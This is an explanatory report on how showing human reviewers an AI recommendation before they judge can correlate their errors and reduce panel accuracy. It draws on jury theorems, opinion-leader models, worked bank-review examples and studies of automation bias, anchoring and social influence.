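# Herding and shared error when human overseers see an AI recommendation before judging

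## The situation and the terms needed to discuss it

Organisations that use AI in important decisions usually leave the final call to a person. Where a mistake would be costly, they often ask several people, in the hope that the others will outvote one person's mistake. That works only if people make mistakes on different cases. When everyone sees the same AI recommendation before judging, it may improve everyone's judgement if it is more reliable than they are, or it may lead them all into the same mistake. Research on herding and shared error is about when each of these happens.

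Suppose nine reviewers must vote to approve or reject a change to a bank's payment software, which is either sound or flawed. An AI system has already examined the change, and each reviewer's screen shows its verdict, "approve". The reviewers sit in separate rooms and cannot see one another's votes. Five votes decide the outcome. In this report, a reviewer is anyone whose job is to judge a case or an AI system's output, and a panel is several reviewers whose judgments on one case are combined by vote, average or discussion.

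### Three procedures

The bank could run this panel in several ways. Under *recommendation first*, the AI's verdict is on the screen when the reviewer opens the file. Under *judgment first*, each reviewer records a vote, then sees the verdict and may change the vote. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls these "concurrent" and "sequential". In one variant, a condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw the advice only when it contradicted the answer they had just given.

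The remaining procedure keeps human and AI judgments apart and combines them afterwards. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a version that needs at most two people. A human and an AI system judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. The bank's panel could apply the same principle by collecting nine unaided votes and then combining them with the AI's verdict under a rule the bank chose beforehand.

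The procedures also leave different records. Under recommendation first, each reviewer casts one vote, and nobody can tell afterwards whether an approval came from reading the code or from reading the AI's verdict. Under judgment first, each reviewer votes before and after seeing the verdict, so the bank can see which votes the AI changed. But reviewers cast their final votes after seeing the same verdict, so a bank that counts only those votes is not counting independent judgments.

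### One reviewer, the panel, and errors that coincide

People often confuse three quantities. A reviewer's accuracy is the share of items that reviewer gets right. The panel's accuracy is the share its combined verdict gets right. The correlation of errors is the degree to which reviewers go wrong on the same items. When this correlation is high, the panel makes shared errors, meaning that so many members get the same case wrong that combining their judgments does not correct the mistake.

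Here are two panels of nine voting on three items. A tick is a correct vote and a cross is a wrong one.

| Item | Panel A, nine votes | Majority in A | Panel B, nine votes | Majority in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✗✗✗ ✓✓✓ ✓✓✓ | right, 6 to 3 | ✓✓✓ ✓✓✓ ✓✓✓ | right, 9 to 0 |
| 2 | ✓✓✓ ✗✗✗ ✓✓✓ | right, 6 to 3 | ✓✓✓ ✓✓✓ ✓✓✓ | right, 9 to 0 |
| 3 | ✓✓✓ ✓✓✓ ✗✗✗ | right, 6 to 3 | ✗✗✗ ✗✗✗ ✗✗✗ | wrong, 0 to 9 |

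Every reviewer in both panels is right on two items out of three. Panel A gets all three items right. Panel B gets two, the same as any one of its nine members working alone, so the other eight add no accuracy. Panel A's result is unrealistically good because its reviewers' errors are spread out to limit overlap. If nine reviewers of the same accuracy made errors independently, their majority would be right on about 86 items in a hundred.

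Votes can become more correlated while each voter's accuracy stays the same. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows this with a model in which voters sometimes follow an outside "opinion leader" who is exactly as accurate as they are. The more often they follow the leader, the more their votes correlate.

An AI system's accuracy usually differs from that of its reviewers, so copying it changes both individual and panel accuracy. Suppose the bank's AI is right on 80 items in a hundred and all nine reviewers copy it. Each reviewer's accuracy rises from 67 to 80, but the panel's falls from 86 to 80. If the AI were right on 90 items, copying it would improve both. Researchers who measured only individual reviewers would report a success in either case.

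The *copying rate*, which Karge writes as π, is the probability that a reviewer adopts the AI's recommendation whatever the reviewer's own view. Using this rate means assuming that reviewers are equally likely to copy good and bad recommendations. Two other rates account for any ability reviewers have to tell the two apart. The *hit rate* is how often a reviewer who was wrong adopts a correct recommendation, and the *false alarm rate* is how often a reviewer who was right adopts a wrong one. Measuring either rate requires knowing what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation, which is a practical reason to record the reviewer's judgment first.

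### Independence, herding, cascades and bias

*Independence* here means that, given the true answer, knowing one reviewer's judgment does not help predict another's. For example, two reviewers are independent on flawed software changes if learning that reviewer 1 missed a flaw makes it no more likely that reviewer 2 missed it too. Independent reviewers can still agree often. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) points out that two competent jurors will tend to vote alike because both respond to whether the defendant did it.

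Dietrich and Spiekermann use the weather to show how this condition can fail. On sunny days their imagined jurors see more good in the defendant, so even when the defendant is innocent, a juror is more likely to vote "innocent" if another juror does, although the two never spoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are independent whenever voters do not influence one another. Shared witness reports, shared methods and the heat of the room all make votes correlated, even when the ballot is secret.

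The AI verdict that all nine reviewers see is a *common source* of this kind, an input that reaches every reviewer and correlates their judgments. Unlike the weather, it carries information about the right answer, so removing it deprives the reviewers of that information.

*Herding* is one possible response to a common source. It is convergence that happens because people follow others, or a common source, instead of their own evidence. If the software change has a glaring flaw and all nine reject it, they have converged without herding. If six of them noticed something odd in the code and all nine approved anyway because the screen showed "approve", they herded. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses "herd" more broadly, for any outcome in which everyone acts alike from some point on, for good reasons or bad, and notes that the word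 has several meanings in economics.

An *information cascade* is something more specific, and it needs people who can see each other's choices. Put the nine reviewers in one room, take away the AI, and let them vote aloud in turn. Bikhchandani and colleagues walk through the opening moves with Ann, Bob and Carol:

- Ann has only her own reading of the item. She approves, and everyone now knows that her reading was favourable.
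- Bob approves if his reading is favourable too. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin.
- Carol has heard two approvals. Ann's reading was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was, so even if Carol's own is unfavourable she does best to approve.

Later reviewers therefore can't tell from Carol's vote what she saw, and each of them is in the same position she was. This is called a cascade, in which a person's best choice does not depend on their private information. A cascade can settle on the wrong answer even when nobody has reasoned badly. If each reviewer's own reading is right two times in three, and sound and flawed items are equally common, Ann's and Bob's votes will start a cascade on the wrong answer two times in nine.

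When the nine reviewers return to their separate rooms and can see the AI's verdict again, they cannot form a cascade, because none of them sees another's vote. They can still all be wrong together if the verdict is wrong and they follow it. A secret ballot would have preserved Carol's information for the panel, but it would not prevent this shared error, because every reviewer still sees the verdict. A reviewer who knows the AI is more accurate may sensibly follow it despite a private doubt, as Carol followed Ann and Bob, and in both cases the panel loses the reviewer's private information.

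*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence and weighing of it, which makes it different from sensible deference. Herding requires a group, but a reviewer working alone shows automation bias by approving a recommendation without opening the file. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and induces in a simulated cockpit. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, a gauge enters the red zone, no message appears, and the participant does not respond. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, the aid prompts a response that the gauges contradict, and the participant makes it anyway. Skitka had told the participants that the aid was fallible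 and that the gauges were always accurate.

For the bank, a mistaken "approve" mostly leads to omission errors, because the reviewer has to find a flaw that the AI didn't flag, while a mistaken "reject" leads to commission errors. Adding colleagues may not prevent either kind. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and in experts as well as novices.

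*Anchoring* is the pull of a previously seen value or answer on a person's later judgment. It can happen without a machine and without any trust in the source. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people given the number 10 and 45 among those given 65. Suppose the bank wanted a risk score from 0 to 100 instead of a vote. A reviewer who would have written 40 alone, but writes 55 after seeing the AI's 80 and reading the whole file, is anchored. A reviewer who sees the 80 and enters it without reading the file shows automation bias.

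Automation bias and anchoring are harder to separate in practice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. They counted a case as automation bias when faulty AI advice overturned an initially correct assessment, and put the rate at about 7%. For anchoring, they estimated how much weight the AI's number had in the final answer, and found it nearly equal to the weight of the expert's own first estimate. But they note that some researchers treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, and that moving halfway towards sound, independent advice would generally be rational. A heavy weight on the AI's number is therefore weak evidence of bias. The wheel of fortune experiment is stronger evidence of anchoring because people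 moved towards a number that told them nothing about the answer.

### Condorcet's theorem, and what nine approvals are worth

The case for asking many people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong (in the simplest version, all to the same degree) and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows through odd sizes. Each vote is like a toss of a coin biased towards the correct answer, and the more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them land on that side.

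The AI recommendation is a common source, so it breaks the independence condition. Sorting the items by whether the AI was right can restore independence. Among the items the AI got wrong, the reviewers' remaining differences may well be independent, but the reviewers may be right less than half the time, which would violate the competence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the two conditions.

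For a large panel, the outcome depends on how much the AI's wrong verdicts lower each member's chance of being right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for majority voting in general. If shared circumstances never push that chance below even odds, the majority still converges on the truth as the panel grows, only more slowly. In cases where they do, adding voters does not correct the majority. So the bank's panel may still reach the right decision when a wrong "approve" sways a third of its reviewers, but not when it sways most of them, even if the bank hires ninety more.

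The same reasoning determines how much evidence agreement provides. Suppose that sound and flawed changes are equally common, and that each reviewer is right two times in three on both kinds. If nine reviewers independently approve a change, the odds are 512 to 1 that it is sound. If all nine copied an AI that is right four times in five, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as from the AI's verdict alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise argue that a majority of people who blindly follow one opinion leader is no wiser than that leader. If each reviewer copies the AI half the time, the odds are about 30 to 1. The vote count is nine approvals in all three cases, so it doesn't show which odds apply.

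Someone reading that sheet probably won't make the discount unprompted. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are very confident in predictions based on inputs that agree, even though inputs often agree because they are redundant, and redundancy lowers accuracy. Unanimity should make the reader ask why the reviewers agree. Nine independent reviewers of this quality would agree completely on fewer than three items in a hundred. If a panel does so week after week, either its work is very easy or its members are taking their answers from a common source.

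A vote against the AI's recommendation should count for more than a vote that matches it. If reviewers copy the AI half the time, an approval that matches the AI's "approve" shifts the odds by only 5 to 4, because it may be a copy. A rejection cannot be a copy, so it keeps its full weight of 2 to 1. Two dissenters on the bank's panel would lose the vote seven to two, but on this simple model their rejections would almost cancel the evidence in the seven approvals.

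## What a shared recommendation does to votes and averages in theory

A panel that always copies the AI is only as accurate as the AI, but most reviewers copy only some of the time. Theorists worked out the effects of partial copying long before AI advice was common, using the opinion-leader model, in which a leader announces a view but does not vote. The model describes the bank's panel if the AI is treated as the leader.

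### The opinion-leader model

A reviewer working alone is right with probability p, and the AI is right with probability q. Each reviewer independently copies the AI's recommendation with probability π and otherwise keeps their own view.

When the AI is right about an item, a reviewer ends up right if their own view was right, which has probability p, or if it was wrong and they copied the AI, which has probability π(1 − p). The total probability is p + π(1 − p). When the AI is wrong, a reviewer ends up right only if their own view was right and they kept it, which has probability p(1 − π). The difference between the two probabilities is π, however accurate the reviewers are.

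Over all items, a reviewer's accuracy is πq + (1 − π)p. This lies between p and q, so copying a better AI always helps the individual. The panel needs one more step. As before, sorting the items by whether the AI was right makes the votes independent within each group. Write M(x) for the chance that a majority is right when its members are independent and each is right with probability x. Then:

panel accuracy = q × M(p + π(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × M(p(1 − π))

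The idea of a leader whom voters follow with some fixed probability goes back at least to 1983, when Grofman, Owen and Feld gave it a symbol in *13 theorems in search of truth*. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) studied dependence in juries and in machines that work as long as most of their components do. Its leader was exactly as competent as the voters. *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) addressed the argument, made by some constitutional scholars, that judges should heed public opinion because so many people hold it. Its model fits AI advice because the leader can be better or worse than the voters. Spiekermann and Goodin found the level of influence at which adding voters no longer brings the majority's chance of being right close to certainty.

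Karge translated the copying rate, π, into the correlation between two reviewers' errors. When the AI and the reviewers are equally accurate, that correlation is π². It is 0.25 when reviewers copy half the time and 0.01 when they copy one time in ten. In this model, a correlation of 0.25 in the bank's records would mean that half the votes are copies, even though an auditor might consider it modest.

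When q and p differ, the covariance of two reviewers' votes is π²q(1 − q). The reviewers' own skill does not affect it, because their votes vary together only through whether the AI was right. Karge divides the covariance by μ(1 − μ), where μ is a reviewer's accuracy after seeing the advice, to get the correlation.

### Nine reviewers and an AI that is right 85% of the time

Suppose each of the bank's nine reviewers is right on 70% of items and the AI is right on 85%. If the reviewers see no advice and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 90.1% of items, which is better than the AI.

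Now let everyone copy half the time. When the AI is right, each reviewer is right with probability 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85, and the majority is right 99.4% of the time. When the AI is wrong, each reviewer is right with probability 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the majority is right only 17.2% of the time. Weighting these results by how often the AI is right and wrong gives:

- one reviewer: 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 77.5%
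- the panel: 0.85 × 0.994 + 0.15 × 0.172 = 87.1%

Each reviewer is now 7.5 percentage points more accurate, but the panel's majority is 3 points less accurate. If nine people were each right 77.5% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right on 96.8% of items. The shared source lowers the panel's accuracy by nearly ten points compared with independent errors.

Arrhenius and Markström (2024) note in *More, better or different?* that in majority voting, M(x) rises more and more slowly as x increases above one half. This explains the loss, because a panel whose members are already good gains little when they improve and loses a lot when they get worse. Here the AI's correct verdicts raise the panel's accuracy from 90.1% to 99.4%, and its wrong verdicts lower it to 17.2%. The drop is almost eight times the size of the gain, so the AI must be right almost eight times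 as often as it is wrong for the panel to break even.

That puts the break-even point at q = 88.7%. An AI that is right on 95% of items would lift the panel to 95.3%, and each reviewer to 82.5%. The AI has to be nearly as good as the unaided panel, and being better than a single reviewer is nowhere near enough. The more people copy, the stricter this gets:

| Copying rate | AI accuracy above which the panel of nine gains |
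|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1.0 | 90% |

A little copying therefore makes this panel more accurate. With the 85%-accurate AI, a copying rate of 0.1 raises the panel's accuracy to 91.3%, but the gain is gone by a rate of 0.3.

### Reviewers who can tell good advice from bad

Blanket copying is a pessimistic assumption, because a reviewer who has read the code and found a flaw is presumably harder to persuade to approve it than one who has found nothing. The hit rate h and the false alarm rate f allow for this difference. When the AI is right, a reviewer is right with probability p + h(1 − p), and when it is wrong, with probability p(1 − f). Blanket copying is the special case in which both rates equal π.

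If reviewers who would have been wrong switch to a correct AI recommendation 34% of the time (the hit rate), and those who would have been right switch to an incorrect one 20% of the time (the false alarm rate), a reviewer is right with probability 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.802 when the AI is right and 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 when it is wrong. Both rates are taken from research on combining human and AI judgments. Individual accuracy is 76.6%, slightly below the 77.5% of the people who copied the AI half the time, but the panel's accuracy is 93.1%.

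The selective reviewers are less accurate individually, but their majority vote is six percentage points more accurate than that of the half-time copiers. The difference comes from the items the AI gets wrong. On those items, each half-time copier is right 35% of the time, but their majority vote is right 17% of the time. Each selective reviewer is right 56% of the time, and their majority vote is right 64% of the time.

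The advice helps because reviewers adopt it more often when it is correct. If they adopted correct and incorrect advice at the same rate of 0.34, the panel would be right on 89.5% of items, slightly less than with no advice. Lowering the rate for incorrect advice from 0.34 to 0.20 raises the panel's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and each reviewer's by only about 1.5.

The same formula tells the bank whether hiring more reviewers would help. For a very large panel, what counts is whether each member's chance of being right stays above one half. On items the AI gets right, reviewers with p above one half pass this test easily. What matters is the items it gets wrong, where the condition is:

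p(1 − f) > ½, or equivalently f < 1 − 1/(2p)

The false alarm rate must stay below about 0.286 for reviewers who are right 70% of the time (p = 0.70), 0.167 for those who are right 60% of the time, and 0.375 for those who are right 80% of the time. If a panel fails this condition, its accuracy approaches q as reviewers are added, so a large panel ends up reproducing the AI with the added expense of many salaries.

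| Panel size | No advice | Copying half the time | h = 0.34, f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 77.5% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 86.2% | 95.6% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 85.0% | 98.3% |

Small panels become more accurate with the advice even when members copy it half the time, because pooling the judgments of only three people adds little accuracy that copying could take away. A panel that copies at this rate is most accurate with nine members, and each pair of reviewers added beyond nine makes it slightly less accurate.

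The right-hand column keeps rising, as the condition implies, but from about fifteen members on, the panel without advice is more accurate. Almost all the mistakes left in a large advised panel are on items the AI got wrong, where the advice has cut each reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 56%. In this model, any false alarm rate above zero makes the advice a net loss once the panel is large enough. That result depends heavily on the questionable assumption that unaided reviewers make independent errors.

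### A guarantee that falls even when the AI is perfect

The calculations so far need exact values of p, q and π. Theorists have also looked for a minimum accuracy that the panel is guaranteed to reach under weaker assumptions. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) derives such a guarantee for any number of options and for voters of unequal ability. Some voters may be malicious, as long as the group is reliable on average.

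Their formula uses the margin Δ, the average probability that reviewers favour the right option minus the average probability that they favour any wrong one. For the bank's yes-or-no votes, Δ is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. With two options and n reviewers, the panel's accuracy is at least:

1 − [q × exp(−½nΔ²(1 − π)²) + (1 − q) × exp(−½n(Δ(1 − π) − π)²)]

The two exponentials cap the chance of a wrong majority when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong. Both come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent votes is likely to stray from its expected value. The guarantee holds only if π is below Δ/(Δ + 1). For the bank this limit is 0.4/1.4, or 0.286, the same as the large-panel condition gives for blanket copying. Karge restates the limit as a correlation for a leader and voters who are equally competent. At the bank's margin, the correlation between two reviewers'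 errors must then stay below about 0.08.

Karge proves that, oddly, the formula's guarantee falls steadily as π rises, whatever the value of q. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, applies the formula to people who form a view, see an AI's top choice and then all revise at the same time. In one example, 50 people choose among three options with a margin of 0.3, a copying rate of 0.1 and an AI that is right only 20% of the time. The guarantee is about 16%, compared with 79% without the AI. Even with an AI that is always right, the guarantee is only 68%.

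The guarantee falls even with a flawless adviser because of a worst-case assumption in the 2024 proof, not because such an adviser makes groups less accurate. The proof covers approval voting, in which people may endorse several options at once, and it assumes that a leader who endorses the right option also endorses all the wrong ones. Copying that ballot adds one vote to every option, so the right option's lead shrinks by the share of people who copied. Karge and colleagues say the falling guarantee is a property of the bound they imported, not a general claim about people working with AI.

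Each of the bank's reviewers casts a single vote, so their AI cannot endorse both answers. With nine reviewers and a copying rate of 0.1, an always-correct AI lowers the guarantee from 51% to 44%, even though it raises the panel's true accuracy from 90.1% to 93.4%. Replacing Δ(1 − π) with Δ(1 − π) + π in the first exponential fixes this for single votes, because a copied vote adds to the margin when the AI is right. The guarantee then rises from 51% to 61%, so it moves in the same direction as the true accuracy.

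The guarantee is also loose. In simulations by Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, it typically required four to ten times as many voters as the task needed, and occasionally twenty times as many. Nine unaided reviewers are enough for the bank to reach 90% accuracy, but the guarantee requires 29. Its limit on π is useful because it marks where large panels start to fail, but its percentages are a poor guide to whether a panel of nine should see AI advice.

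An older guarantee, which Arrhenius and Markström take from the political scientist Krishna Ladha, works better on this question. It requires only the reviewers' average accuracy and the correlation between each pair of votes. For the bank's panel, it gives 63% without advice, 61% with half-time copying and 73% with selective use. All three figures are far below the true values, but they are in the right order.

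### Averages

Many panels produce a number. Suppose the bank asks for a risk score from 0 to 100, averages the nine answers and acts on the mean. Theorists usually judge such an estimate by its squared error, the square of its distance from the truth, averaged over many cases.

Let each reviewer's own estimate be unbiased, with an error variance of s², and let the AI's be unbiased with an error variance of v. All errors are independent. Each reviewer gives the AI's number weight w and their own estimate weight 1 − w. The squared error of one reviewer's answer is then:

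(1 − w)²s² + w²v

Averaging n answers divides the first term by n, because the reviewers' own errors partly cancel. It leaves the second term alone, because all n answers contain the same AI error. The squared error of the mean is:

(1 − w)²s²/n + w²v

A reviewer who wants to be accurate should choose w = s²/(s² + v), which gives each source influence in proportion to its precision. The group's mean is most accurate when w = s²/(s² + nv), which is smaller whenever there is more than one reviewer. The AI's number is one piece of information, but it enters the mean through every reviewer, so it gets too much weight.

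If s² and v are both 100, a reviewer and the AI are each typically off by ten points. An individual reviewer does best by giving the AI's recommendation a weight of 0.5, which halves their squared error from 100 to 50. But when every reviewer uses that weight, the squared error of the group's average rises from 11.1 to 27.8. The best weight for the group is 0.1, which lowers its squared error only to 10.0.

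If the AI is much better, say v = 9, an individual does best by giving its advice a weight of 0.92. At that weight the advice lowers the group's error to about 7.7, but a weight of 0.55 would have lowered it to 5.0.

| AI error variance | Weight on the AI | One reviewer's squared error | The group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no advice | 0 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 (best for the individual) | 50 | 27.8 |
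| 100 | 0.10 (best for the group) | 82 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 0.92 (best for the individual) | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 0.55 (best for the group) | 22.8 | 5.0 |

The table shows that if the bank scores its reviewers on individual accuracy, it gives them a reason to rely on the AI more than is good for the panel, even though none of them is biased or lazy. Giving the AI a weight of one half would be sensible for any reviewer working alone, and it is roughly the balance that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts.

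The formula implies that any weight up to twice the group's best one leaves the mean more accurate than no advice, so the reviewers in the first example could give the AI a weight of up to 0.2 without making the mean less accurate. If each reviewer instead chooses the weight that makes their own estimate most accurate, two reviewers always gain as a group, but a larger group gains only when v is smaller than s²/(n − 2). For nine reviewers, the AI's error variance has to be less than a seventh of one reviewer's.

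Adding more people doesn't remove the AI's error from the average either. At a weight of 0.5 and v = 100, a quarter of the AI's error variance remains, so the group's squared error never falls below 25. An average is easier to repair than a vote, because an organiser who knows the AI's number and the weight it received can subtract the excess afterwards.

### When reviewers and the AI fail on the same cases

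All of this assumes that reviewers working alone make independent errors. Reviewers who read the same file rarely do, because some software flaws are hard for everyone to find.

Suppose a quarter of the bank's items are hard. Reviewers are right on 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, and the AI is right on 95% and 55%. Overall accuracy is still 70% for reviewers and 85% for the AI. Within each group, errors are independent and reviewers again copy the AI half the time.

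| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| The AI | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Panel of nine, no advice | 98.0% | 26.7% | 80.2% |
| Panel of nine, copying half the time | 96.2% | 50.4% | 84.8% |

The advice now helps the panel, although p, q and π are the same as in the example where it did harm. The difference is that the unaided panel's accuracy has dropped from 90.1% to 80.2%. Its majority was already wrong on most hard items, so following the AI could do little harm there. On the easy items the earlier result still holds, and the advice lowers the panel's accuracy by almost two percentage points.

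If errors are independent, the unaided panel would have been right in 90% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so copying the AI loses a very good check on its errors. In the example with hard items, the panel would have been right in about 45% of those cases.

The advice helps even if the AI is no better than a reviewer on the hard items. If both are right on 40% of the hard items and the AI is right on every easy one, the AI's overall accuracy is again 85%. The copying panel is then right on 84.2% of items, still four percentage points above the panel without advice.

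Large panels change even more. Without advice, a huge panel gets all the easy items right and all the hard ones wrong, so it scores 75%. If reviewers copy the AI half the time, the panel reproduces the AI's answers and scores 85%. Large panels are therefore better off without advice only if no items mislead most reviewers, and few organisations could be confident of that.

Now suppose the nine reviewers' estimates are averaged, and something in the files misleads all nine in the same way, accounting for 30 of each reviewer's 100 units of error variance. The squared error of their unaided mean is then 37.8, instead of the 11.1 it would be if their errors were independent. If the same thing doesn't mislead the AI, whose error variance is also 100, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5 reduces the group's error to 34.4. If it misleads the AI to the same degree, the error rises to 49.4. An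 AI no more accurate than the reviewers therefore helps when its mistakes differ from theirs. In the voting example, by contrast, the AI could share the reviewers' weaknesses and still help because it was much more accurate on the other items.

A bank therefore needs to know how often its reviewers err together without advice, as well as p, q and π. Measuring this requires a set of unaided judgments on the same items.

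*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with showing that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between pairs can differ greatly in how often their majority is right. Arrhenius and Markström describe an extreme case in which a bare majority of voters, its members changing at random, is right every time. In a panel of nine, this means exactly five correct votes on each item, so the panel is never wrong even though each reviewer is right only 56% of the time. The reviewers' errors are negatively correlated, since one person's mistake makes another's less likely, whereas a shared source pushes the correlation in the positive direction.

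### When the AI's bias cancels the reviewers'

The formulas for averages also assumed that nobody is biased, but averaging does not remove a bias that all reviewers share. If the reviewers' scores are too high by b on average and the AI's are too high by c, the squared error of the group's mean gains the term [(1 − w)b + wc]².

In the earlier case, where reviewers and AI both have an error variance of 100, suppose the reviewers also overestimate risk by ten points. Without advice, the group's squared error is 111.1, of which 100 is bias. An unbiased AI with a weight of 0.5 halves the bias and reduces the total to 52.8. An AI that underestimates by ten points cancels the bias, leaving 27.8. One that overestimates by ten points results in an error of 127.8, which is worse than no advice.

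This AI was harmful when the reviewers were unbiased. At the same weight of 0.5, an unbiased AI helps if the reviewers share a bias of about five points or more.

Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa studied this kind of cancellation in *Effective but untrustworthy*. In their simulations, a person combines their own estimate with an AI's, weighting each by its precision, as in the formula for the individually best weight. If the person believes that 60% of an image is dark when the truth is 50%, and gives both estimates equal weight, a correct AI estimate of 50% brings the combined estimate to 55%, while an incorrect one of 40% brings it to the true 50%.

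They then tested 512 people, who judged whether more than half of an image made of dark and light tiles was dark. On their own, participants tended to say yes too readily. Each group then saw verdicts from a fictional AI that switched to "yes" at 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60% dark. The AI that switched at 55%, which countered the participants' bias, brought their own switching point to 49.4%, almost the ideal 50%. With the accurate AI, which switched at 50%, their switching point was 48.0%.

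Participants' accuracy on difficult images supports a weaker conclusion, that they did about as well with the AI of opposing bias as with the accurate one, but no better. Their accuracy was 73.8% with the AI that switched at 55%, which had the opposing bias, and 75.7% with the accurate AI. Among participants who saw the AI that switched at 40%, which was biased in the same direction as they were, accuracy fell from about 65% to 51%.

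The participants made perceptual judgments individually, and nobody combined their answers. They placed more trust in an AI whose bias matched their own, which is troubling for a panel. If people choose or follow advisers on that basis, they will tend to adopt the ones that deepen their shared error, and averaging the panel's answers cannot remove that error.

### Unequal copying, conversation and several AI systems

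The opinion-leader model gives everyone the same copying rate. Some people surely copy more than others, and Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues list varying rates as future work. For the bank's panel, varying the rate makes little difference. If three reviewers always copy the 85%-accurate AI and six never do, the panel is right on 90.4% of items. If all nine copy it a third of the time, the panel is right on 89.6%.

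The model also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another, so it leaves out effects such as information cascades. Braha and de Aguiar simulate people who hear from a few committed leaders and also keep influencing each other before they vote. This interaction can make the majority less accurate than if people responded only to the leaders. The loss is greatest in networks where a few members have most of the connections. But the simulated people start with no reliable information of their own, so the simulation exaggerates the danger for reviewers who have read the file.

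A bank could get advice with less shared error by using more than one AI system. Suppose three systems are each right on 85% of items and make independent errors. Each system advises three of the nine reviewers, and every reviewer copies the advice half the time. Individual accuracy is still 77.5%, but the panel's accuracy rises from 87.1% with one system to 94.0% with three, because one system's mistake now reaches only a third of the votes. Independence is a strong assumption, since the systems' developers may have used similar data and methods. Karge and colleagues note that leaders who always err together are equivalent to a single leader. If the three systems did so, the panel's accuracy would fall back to 87.1%.

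## Experiments on people who see other people's answers

The formula for averages predicts that people who rely on a shared figure can each become more accurate while their average does not. Researchers have argued since 2011 about whether this happens when people see one another's answers. They agree about more of the data than their papers' titles suggest, and much of the argument is about whether individual accuracy or the accuracy of the average matters more.

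### Six questions in Zurich

The argument began with *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011). They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich and put them in groups of twelve, with each student in a separate cubicle. Each student answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and no information about the others' estimates on the remaining two. They earned money for good estimates in every round but not for agreeing with the others, and nobody learned the right answer until after the fifth estimate.

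Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. On the murder question, the true figure was 198, but the first estimates averaged 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean as the group's answer. It averages orders of magnitude, so huge guesses count for less, and here it came to 174.

They then measured the group's collective error, which is the squared distance between its answer and the truth, and the diversity of the estimates, which is their variance around that answer, both on this logarithmic scale. Seeing other people's estimates reduced the diversity a lot but barely changed the collective error. When students saw nothing between rounds, neither changed much.

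The students had converged without their groups becoming more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also scored each group from 0 to 6 by how centrally the truth lay among its twelve estimates. A group scored 6 if six estimates fell on either side of the truth, and 0 if all twelve fell on the same side. Seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one point and made the students more confident. The groups' final answers were therefore misleading, because they were confident and close together but the truth often lay near the edge of their range.

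### Better individuals, same average

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students' own estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and explained why it had to happen. Their explanation is an identity that holds for any set of estimates, with every error squared:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

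Suppose three of the bank's reviewers give a software change risk scores of 45, 60 and 75, and the right score is 50. Their mean is 60, so the collective error is 100. The diversity is 150 and the average individual error is 250. Each reviewer then sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, which gives 52.5, 60 and 67.5. The average individual error falls to 137.5, but the mean is still 60, and the range of the three scores no longer includes the right score.

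Which error matters depends on how an organisation uses its reviewers. The bank benefits from the improvement Farrell pointed to if it gives each file to one reviewer, but not if it averages nine scores, because averaging would have removed the spread anyway. The Zurich groups' answers did not get worse, so the experiment is weak evidence that influence makes groups less accurate. It is better evidence that influence makes a group look more reliable than it is.

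Farrell also linked the students' growing confidence to their growing rewards. Rauhut and colleagues replied that students stated their confidence before learning what they had earned. Still, individual estimates had improved, so students were partly right to feel surer of their own.

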